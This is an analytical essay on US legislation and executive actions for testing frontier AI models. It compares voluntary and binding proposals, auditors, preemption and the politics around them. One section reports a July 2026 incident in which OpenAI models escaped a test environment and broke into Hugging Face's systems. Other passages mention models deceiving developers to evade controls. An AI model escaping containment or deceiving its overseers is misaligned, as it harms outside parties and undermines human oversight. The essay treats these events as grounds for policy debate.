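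A mistake in the definition would do little harm for now, because being covered places no duties on a developer. It would do much more harm if Congress later used the definition in a law with binding duties.

### One model, from agreement to report

Suppose an American developer's staff suspect that its new model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and the developer wants the government to test it before release. The table shows how the committee's text applies to this case. "Shall" marks an official's duty, "may" a choice, and "silent" a point the text does not settle.

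| Step | Committee text |
|---|---|
| The director publishes a definition that covers the model | Shall publish one within 180 days; its content is largely the director's choice |
| The developer asks for an agreement | May; the director shall have a process ready |
| The director accepts the request | Silent |
| The two sides settle when testing starts, how long it lasts and what access the testers get | Silent |
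| The centre tests the model for cyber risks | Shall evaluate US covered systems; silent on which ones and how many |
| The director consults science, energy, defence, homeland security and intelligence officials | Shall |
| The centre gives the developer its findings | Silent |
| The developer fixes a serious flaw or delays the release | Silent |
| The director publishes the evaluation | May |
| The Commerce secretary reports to Congress | Shall, every year; silent on individual models |

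The quality of the test depends largely on the terms of access. A team that receives the model two days before launch, with every safeguard on, will learn much less than a team that has it for two months with the safeguards off. The bill leaves these terms to negotiation. It also lets the developer decide whether to release the model, even if the centre finds that it could disable part of a power grid and the director warns the White House.

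The bill does not cover what happens if the developer withdraws halfway through testing. It sets no notice period or penalty, and it does not settle whether the centre may finish its analysis or must return the developer's material, so the agreement would have to cover these points. The bill's confidentiality rules would still protect whatever the developer had already handed over. The centre would lose access to the unreleased model, but once the model was on sale, the director could test the public version without the developer's consent. The developer might therefore lose nothing by withdrawing, while the government would lose time and its view of the model without safeguards.

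### How the 2024 bill differed

Obernolte's earlier bill, H.R. 9497, had a different emphasis. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a centre for research on the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems, a phrase it repeats in various forms throughout. Evaluating models was optional, listed among the activities the centre's work "may include". The centre would have had to support research on safety risks "across several timescales" and assess scenarios in which AI could endanger economic or national security. However, the bill did not include a process for testing agreements, classified evaluations or a comparison with foreign adversaries.

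The 2024 centre would also have looked more like a scientific institute. It would have had a consortium like the Senate bill's, and a confidential channel through which staff or members of the public could report breaches of scientific integrity. H.R. 9363 has no consortium, and its integrity clause covers only the review of publications. It is clearer about leadership, because it requires the appointment of a director with suitable experience, whereas under the 2024 bill the head of NIST, or a designee, would also have been the centre's director. Both bills deny the centre regulatory power. The 2024 bill also stated explicitly that no company had to share its data, and it would have lasted six years instead of five.

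H.R. 8516, which Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April 2026, uses the same five words as the 2024 text, including "safety", according to the version on the website Bill Sponsor. The Trump administration had already taken "safety" out of the centre's name. Obernolte's new bill dropped the word two months after H.R. 8516, so the omission looks deliberate.

### Why test inside government

Companies and universities can test models for many things, but not when the tests require classified information. Gottheimer said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He was arguing for mandatory reviews, but his point also supports voluntary testing. A developer cannot learn from public sources alone how much its model would help someone build a weapon. A government office that works with weapons scientists and intelligence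 agencies can assess this better. Developers also have a reason to seek this testing, since no company wants its product to enable an attack.

Obernolte's "regulatory toolbox" has a broader purpose. It implies that the centre would work out how to evaluate a model, and sector regulators would apply the method under laws they already enforce. Each agency would then need fewer AI specialists of its own, and people who know the sector would still make the rules.

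H.R. 9363 would supply only some of those tools. Regulators could use the centre's methods and its tests of public models, but the bill bars them from regulating a developer's related activities using what that developer hands over. None of the agencies the bill names for the director to consult regulates medicines, aircraft or banks, so the regulators that do would take part only if the director considered them relevant. A medical-device regulator would also learn little about X-ray software from a test of whether a chatbot helps with chemical weapons.

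The bill does better on continuity, Obernolte's other argument. The testing agreements and the evaluation of Chinese models would be statutory duties, so a future director could not drop them as low priorities. If the bill became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, so it would cover the change of president in January 2029 but not the inauguration of 2033. It would also guarantee that the post of director exists, but not that anyone stays in it. Chris Fall was director for three months, the same length of time that the bill allows for filling the post.

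Security is also easier to agree on than safety. The House Science Committee's summary of the bill, in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, puts national and economic security first, voluntary collaboration second and NIST's non-regulatory role third. Republicans worried about either China or regulation can support that. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, even suggested that the centre might need more money than the proposed amendments would have authorized. Democrats had their own reason to support the bill. Foushee, an original co-sponsor, said she was proud to have advanced measures to "improve federal capacity to test and evaluate frontier AI systems" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026).

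However, the unanimous vote is weaker evidence for the security framing than it looks, because the committee approved ten AI bills that day, on subjects from school lessons to the energy use of data centres, and none drew more than one vote against. The earlier H.R. 9497, which had "safety" in its text, also had support from both parties and from AI companies. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists three Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors for it, while AIP lists five Republicans and two Democrats for H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers.

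On these numbers, the new framing may have gained Republican co-sponsors and lost Democratic ones. That made sense in a Republican House. It will help less in January, although a bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate. The new framing has not yet led to a floor vote. Saxena quotes Obernolte as calling the legislative process "frustratingly slow" in September and reports that he thought the separate bills could be combined for a vote in December.

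### What happens to the rest of AI safety

One objection is that a centre built around national security will neglect dangers that do not threaten national security, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm or a medical model that invents a diagnosis. The committee's substitute does not contain the word "safety".

The centre's duties are broader than the bill's title suggests. It would measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems, including national security risks and economic security risks", and the word "including" allows for other risks. The director could evaluate any system he or she considered relevant, and would support guidance on reliability as well as security. Those terms would allow a test of the medical model.

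Under the Democratic amendments, the centre would now also work on agents, on whether anyone can explain a model's behaviour, and on AI systems that help build their successors. These parts of the safety agenda have little to do with foreign enemies, but they especially interest researchers who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI.

Other offices could do some of the remaining work. Section 22A would still give NIST's laboratories their general role in AI, and the director would have to avoid duplicating it needlessly. At the same markup, the committee approved separate bills under which NIST would collect reports of AI flaws and failures (H.R. 9333), support standards for detecting synthetic content (H.R. 8893) and develop templates for documenting models (H.R. 6461). Dividing the work this way would let a small centre concentrate on tests that require secret information, while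 people without clearances did the rest. But any of these bills could fail on its own, and H.R. 9363 would not make up for the lost work.

The objection is strongest as a point about priorities. Tests of covered systems would be compulsory, while studies of medical chatbots or hiring software would be optional and would compete for the same staff. A director who is short of staff will do the compulsory work first. The bill would therefore do more for people who fear a catastrophic attack than for patients, job applicants or children. At the markup, Foushee offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have added child-safety assessments to the bill.

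## The case against a statute

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, led the opposition to the 2024 Senate bill. His main charge was regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the government bodies that oversee them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reproduces his opening statement at the markup of 31 July 2024. In it, he argued that wealthy AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the safety frameworks, and then applaud the bureaucracy that results. Smaller competitors then bear the cost, he said, and innovation moves to China.

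Cruz called the existential dangers of AI "theoretical" and wanted Congress to keep its AI laws "incremental and targeted". His model was the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with Amy Klobuchar to combat sexual deepfakes. According to MeriTalk, he said the Senate bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by the president's political staff and people from the largest technology companies.

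Three large companies, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, did endorse the bill that week, Transformer reported. But Axios (2024) found support among small technology companies too, and a large company may want common tests for ordinary reasons, such as selling abroad. A voluntary guideline also does little to hold back a competitor unless customers or a later law require it.

### What Cruz tried to change

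Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the session. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024), Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) and a year-end review by Axios (2024) describe six of them.

| Cruz's amendment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rescind President Biden's executive order on AI | Failed, 14 to 12 |
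| Replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the order, Biden's AI Bill of Rights and anything similar | No support from other senators |
| Remove environmental impact assessments | Failed |
| Require Congress to approve technology agreements with foreign governments | Failed |
| Restrict federal AI guidance on race and sex | Adopted |
| Keep people with ties to Big Tech out of AI policy work | Adopted |

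The vote on Biden's order split along party lines, but no one else supported Cruz's attempt to replace the bill. Republicans on the committee apparently disliked the order much more than they disliked the institute. Three of them, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, sponsored the bill. Cantwell, the committee's chair, objected that Biden's order was not in any of the legislation before the committee.

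Cruz's objections to the content of federal guidance had more success. He complained that NIST's risk framework for generative AI treated misinformation, environmental impacts and historical biases as "extraordinary" risks. According to MeriTalk, the amendment on race and sex required the White House science office to issue a statement that agencies' AI policies should not include guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer's account suggests the amendment also covered guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", which could have limited the institute's work on bias.

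The amendment on foreign agreements reflected his fear that officials would "backdoor the EU's regulations" into American guidance. Cantwell agreed that Congress should hear more about such agreements but wanted officials to keep the flexibility to make them.

### How the 2024 bills died

After the November 2024 election, supporters hoped to attach the institute to the annual defence bill. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* quotes Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor, as "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would move. But the negotiators' final text of 7 December left out many AI bills, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2025).

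Axios attributes the Senate bill's exclusion to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who saw the bill as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. A few senators can be enough to keep a measure out of a must-pass bill, because negotiators usually avoid additions that could start a fight. Opponents also had good reason to wait, since Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee and Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said that after the election Senate Republicans had walked away from more than a year of work.

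The House bill depended largely on the same year-end negotiations. Neither bill came with dedicated funding, and Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, thought this would limit either version. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise", he told NOTUS. He blamed Republicans for refusing anything that might cost money or look like regulation.

Young said that nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the policy, and that he was happy to rename the institute. Cruz's capture argument was substantive, although it had little to do with how NIST measures AI systems. Since then, President Trump has revoked Biden's order and the sponsors have dropped "safety" from the name. These changes remove the parts of Cruz's case that concerned Biden.

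Cruz still prefers less regulation. In September 2025 he proposed letting companies request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations, as Roll Call (2025) reported. S. 3952 is still in the committee he chairs. He will lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

### A regulator by degrees

Another objection is that a voluntary office slowly becomes a regulator. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews and Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, make this argument about President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI. Crews warns against arrangements that "transform voluntary collaboration into an unofficial system of AI governance", and Melugin thinks the order leaves plenty of room for "future regulatory overreach".

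This could plausibly happen to the centre. Officials could define which models deserve attention, and leading developers could submit theirs to stay on good terms with the government. Customers could then begin to expect a test, and Congress could eventually attach penalties to the existing definition. The Great American AI Act offers some support for this fear, because it added mandatory duties to text from the Senate's voluntary bill.

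S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 would both deny the centre's officials new enforcement power. That would stop officials from turning guidance into orders on their own, but a later Congress could remove the limit. Even if the centre were left out of law, Congress could give regulatory power to another agency, as Gottheimer's bill would do with the National Security Agency (NSA).

CEI's warning also concerned an action a president took without Congress. A president can remove a limit in an executive order by signing a new order, but only Congress could remove a limit in a statute. Someone who fears creeping regulation therefore has a reason to support a narrow statute, if they trust Congress to keep it narrow.

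### A fixed design for a changing technology

AI may also change faster than Congress can amend a law. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and a leader of the president's AI task force, comes close to this argument but does not apply it to the centre's bills. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he acknowledges concerns about controlling more capable systems but says safeguards will keep evolving with the technology. He points to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as ways to hold developers accountable.

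The executive branch can move faster than Congress, as the June order shows. President Trump declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May, PBS reported, and signed a revised one on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. If Congress had put 90 days into a statute, it would have had to pass another act to change the number.

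The voluntary bills avoid most of this problem because they leave technical decisions to officials. H.R. 9363, for example, leaves the definition of a covered system to them. The objection is stronger against bills that write testing periods or cost thresholds into law.

### Duplication

The claim that a statutory centre would duplicate work at NIST's laboratories or the Energy Department is harder to attribute to a particular opponent. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who joined the 2024 Senate bill, argued the opposite. He told NOTUS that the government could not afford to have "every single agency or department trying to hire their own AI experts", and that experts based at NIST could serve them all.

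Two offices may still build similar tests. The joint testbeds in S. 3952 and the instruction in H.R. 9363 to avoid needless duplication should reduce that risk, but neither eliminates it.

But agencies can duplicate each other's work even without a statute. The June order sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, although the centre was already testing models for cyber risks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggests that assessments under the order may build on the centre's evaluations, but the order does not require this.

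### What the executive has done without Congress

President Trump is the most prominent advocate of managing AI without new regulation. He has praised "tremendous self-policing" by the industry and, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, ruled out federal AI regulation. But Kratsios, a member of his administration, has backed writing the centre into law, so the argument that it needs no statute rests mostly on what the president has done without one.

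The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and help choose the trusted partners that would receive the model next. The 30-day period comes before those partners receive the model, which may happen well before public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

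On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Companies commit to monitor their models for cyber, biological and other risks, maintain a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have their boards review the results. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force.

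Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its head. The other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Crowell & Moring expects a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

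| Executive action | What developers agreed to or may do | The centre's place |
|---|---|---|
| June order | May give the government early access for up to 30 days | Not named; lead agencies must consult Commerce through NIST's director |
| September accord | Internal controls, audits and board reviews | No role in the four layers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Agreed to dates for carrying out the accord | No NIST official among the named leaders |

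The force has produced a timetable. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Six major companies accepted these dates within about ten weeks, while Congress has not passed even a voluntary bill in more than two years, which is a serious argument for executive action.

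But these arrangements do not replace the centre. The order's classified tests concern cyber capabilities, while the centre's voluntary agreements also cover biological and chemical risks. The accord relies on auditors hired by the companies, which have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If each auditor uses a different test, their clean reports will be hard to compare. The centre could supply common methods under NIST's existing powers, but a statute would make the work a lasting duty that the next task force could not ignore.

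### Do releases now need approval?

The published order gives no official the power to block a release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes George Ng, technology chief at a content moderation company, who expects the framework to let agencies see threats earlier without creating an approval regime. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the framework as "voluntary and phased".

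It is harder to tell how the framework works in practice. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) asked whether it would be "truly voluntary". The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

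Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios account, based on three unnamed sources, that the classified framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. According to that account, the government reviews a model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it for 30 days. That would be a considerable burden for a company whose staff rely on its latest model, but the account describes participation as voluntary.

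A developer can therefore refuse a review without breaking the order, but it may not feel free to do so, because the government buys AI systems and controls exports. The export power has already figured in a decision about Anthropic's models. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company would lose anything by refusing. In a public statute, Congress could openly decide whether refusal should carry a penalty.

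## The case for a centre that can compel developers

A voluntary centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer can refuse, withdraw halfway, or release the model despite the testers' concerns. More staff and better methods would not change this, so a growing number of lawmakers want binding rules.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicine. Drug companies must run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, while AI developers largely decide whether their own products are safe. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. The comparison is limited because a drug trial tests a product against a particular disease, whereas nobody has agreed on the tests a general-purpose model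 should pass, so a law could force a company to hand over its model before anyone knew how to judge it.

Members of Congress have already proposed compulsory testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market.

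### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI models and tools, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI described the evaluation as an internal test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and that it involved a model the company had not released.

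The centre's voluntary agreements with developers are meant to find dangers before a model reaches the public. In this case, a company suffered damage before release, during an OpenAI test, and had no say in how it was run. Because the agreements are voluntary, they protect outsiders only as far as the developer chooses.

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made this argument when she and two colleagues published their plan for the SAFE AI Act in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her as saying that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the breach by seeking new rules on keeping models contained.

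Other lawmakers saw the breach as a reason to improve voluntary testing. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would have the centre track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Its evaluators could ask developers how much of that work goes ahead without human review. Harrigan's office said taking part would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk, so the government would get a better view of the problem only at companies willing to answer.

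### Cantwell's change of course

In February, Maria Cantwell co-sponsored S. 3952, the Senate bill for a voluntary standards centre. On 7 October she released a framework that would make NIST's standards binding on frontier models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has six points and no legislative text. The standards would cover catastrophic risks such as loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments", and would apply to open-source models too. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review.

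Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to publish the risks they found and report serious incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

The framework doesn't specify how the standards would be enforced. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Until Cantwell settles this, it is hard to tell how much more force her standards would have than the voluntary ones in S. 3952. She could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, which would give her views more weight.

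### Five proposals compared

Five other proposals are detailed enough to compare. Trahan's office summarises the two that she wrote with Obernolte in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. MeriTalk describes Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. A dash marks a point that these accounts do not cover.

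| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, with private auditors checking | Developers, with private auditors checking | National Security Agency (NSA) | Private auditors | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What triggers a check | Developer's size; each new model needs a public report | Developer's size; each new model needs a public report | First release, or deployment after a substantial change | Planned release | Internal use or release |
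| Can government block release? | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | Yes, for a limited time, if catastrophe is imminent | Generally yes, unless the review misses its deadline | Yes, release needs approval | Yes, if the danger seems unacceptable |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties |
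| State law | Overrides laws aimed at AI development for three years | July: bars new duties in three areas. November: overrides only weaker laws | — | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Start | — | Main rules due within 180 days | — | — | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
| The centre's role | Licenses auditors, receives reports, writes voluntary guidance | None in the July bill; a new under secretary is in charge | — | — | Can set limits on development |

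The draft Great American AI Act would build the new system around the centre, which would also receive incident reports. Developers would normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks after that draft, does not mention the centre. It makes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint, responsible for rulemaking, licensing and incident reports. The new office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, on developers' safety frameworks, auditors' licences, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. It would have to hire staff while writing them, even though the centre already employs people who test models.

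Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill text had not appeared a week after Trahan published her summary of the changes.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model unless the Commerce secretary intervened. An overstretched office would fail to stop some dangerous models under FRONTIER and delay some safe ones under MONITOR.

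Gottheimer's bill falls between the two. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That would protect companies from an indefinite wait, but the models hardest to evaluate would be the most likely to reach the market without a finished review.

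Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The sponsors followed their November outline with a discussion draft in early December. The draft would require models to meet federal safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

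The centre could also make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into developing its models, such as computing power. It could require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limiting capability growth would first require an agreed way of measuring capabilities. This unusually coercive power would therefore depend on the kind of measurement work NIST already does.

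Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a more specific limit on the pace of AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline of 30 November includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, considers a slowdown inadequate, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

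### Would these bills have prevented the breach?

The strongest powers in several of these bills would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The American AI Security Act and the MONITOR Act focus on the release of models, and OpenAI had not released this one. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. However, the July attack began during a structured test, and the act covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast points out.

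The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would have to address internal use in their safety frameworks and report any loss of control as a critical safety incident. An emergency order would be harder to justify. The secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company would probably not meet that test unless officials had reason to expect a much worse attack.

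The definition of an incident also matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft, unlike state laws, did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act includes such deception, but only when it occurs outside tests designed to look for it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

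Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what happened. An evaluator based at OpenAI might have noticed that the test environment was too weak, although a developer's own experiments could still go wrong before the official tests began. Some of the proposals would give a government official a reason to examine containment before a breach, though none can guarantee that it holds.

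### How independent verification would work

The Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act all rely on licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version.

Suppose over the past three years a developer has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on developing AI, and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have to hire an IVO because it falls in the bill's top tier, which covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. A rival that had spent the same but earned $4 billion would not have to. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

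The under secretary would first write the licensing rules and decide which organizations qualify. Under the earlier draft, the centre could revoke the licence of any independent verification organization (IVO) that lacked independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

An annual audit would then check whether the developer had followed its published safety framework. The IVO would assess whether the framework, and the developer's efforts to carry it out, were good enough. This second check matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework. The IVO would have access to unredacted records and assessments at any time.

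The FRONTIER Act would require a company's precautions to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but this standard is open to dispute. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that expectation to justify a serious danger, and two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The under secretary could set minimum requirements for frameworks, but Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

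The developer would publish a redacted report of its annual audit. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the decision in federal court.

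The last part is liability for harm that a model causes despite the checks. The Great American AI Act draft would give IVOs immunity from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention immunity, and the bill would prohibit IVOs from making material misrepresentations in their reports. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would help a future victim in Hugging Face's position claim compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that gives other duties consequences, but also as the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

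### Private auditors or government testers

Supporters of IVOs think a private market can keep up with AI better than a government office can. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the policy group Fathom, who wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". He argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should not fix detailed rules in law. Competing auditors could develop better tests, hire specialists at private-sector salaries and share the work if the number of developers grew.

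The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims already depend on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they select. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. An auditor with so few possible clients would have a lot to lose by giving one of them a bad report. Competition would then reward leniency as well as skill, unless auditors feared losing their licence more than losing a client.

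The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on IVOs' independence. These reports could expose a problem but would not stop a developer from hiring a friendly auditor. Restoring the earlier draft's immunity for auditors would weaken the accountability for outcomes that Freedman wants. A stronger reform would let the government assign auditors, or pay them from a common fund that developers contribute to.

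The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of auditors. Government testers would also avoid the clearance problem that Gottheimer raised. However, the effectiveness of a mandatory pre-release test would depend on how well the centre could keep up with every new model. If it were understaffed, it might miss the same flaws as a timid private auditor.

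The two approaches can be combined, as Cantwell's aide explained to Roll Call. National-security officials could test whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, while private specialists test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would make good use of each group's expertise, but someone in government would still have to decide what to do if their findings conflicted.

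### The price of a national rule

The dispute over preemption, where federal law overrides state law, has shaped these bills as much as the argument about testing. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden for three years state laws aimed specifically at AI development, but not generally applicable laws or rules on how people use AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made much the same argument for the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

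A developer might accept audits and fines in exchange for one national rule, but safety advocates could lose stronger state protections and get a weak federal law in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI also objected to the preemption and that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

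The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to new state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Its main targets were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's November revision conceded more to the critics by making the federal rules a minimum. Hashim and colleagues find that neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would override stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

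It also removes the preemption of state laws that industry and many Republicans want in return. Cruz has said a federal standard would have to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a competing draft that would override some state laws, including California's. A Senate bill will still need Republican votes next year, so preemption could return as part of a compromise. Lieu has already said he would reject federal standards that states could not exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast.

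### Trust, delay and two jobs for one office

The main practical objection to compulsion is that developers would trust the centre less. A company that fears a fine may give testers only what the law requires, have lawyers review every document and write less down.

Supporters of binding rules can reply that access would no longer depend on trust. The earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft would also protect employees who report violations, with reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates. Some developers are asking for rules themselves. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices in September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse, and Anthropic's draft would require testing and independent evaluation. But supporting legislation commits a company to little until it sees the final text, and neither company has promised to cooperate willingly with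 whichever inspectors Congress sends.

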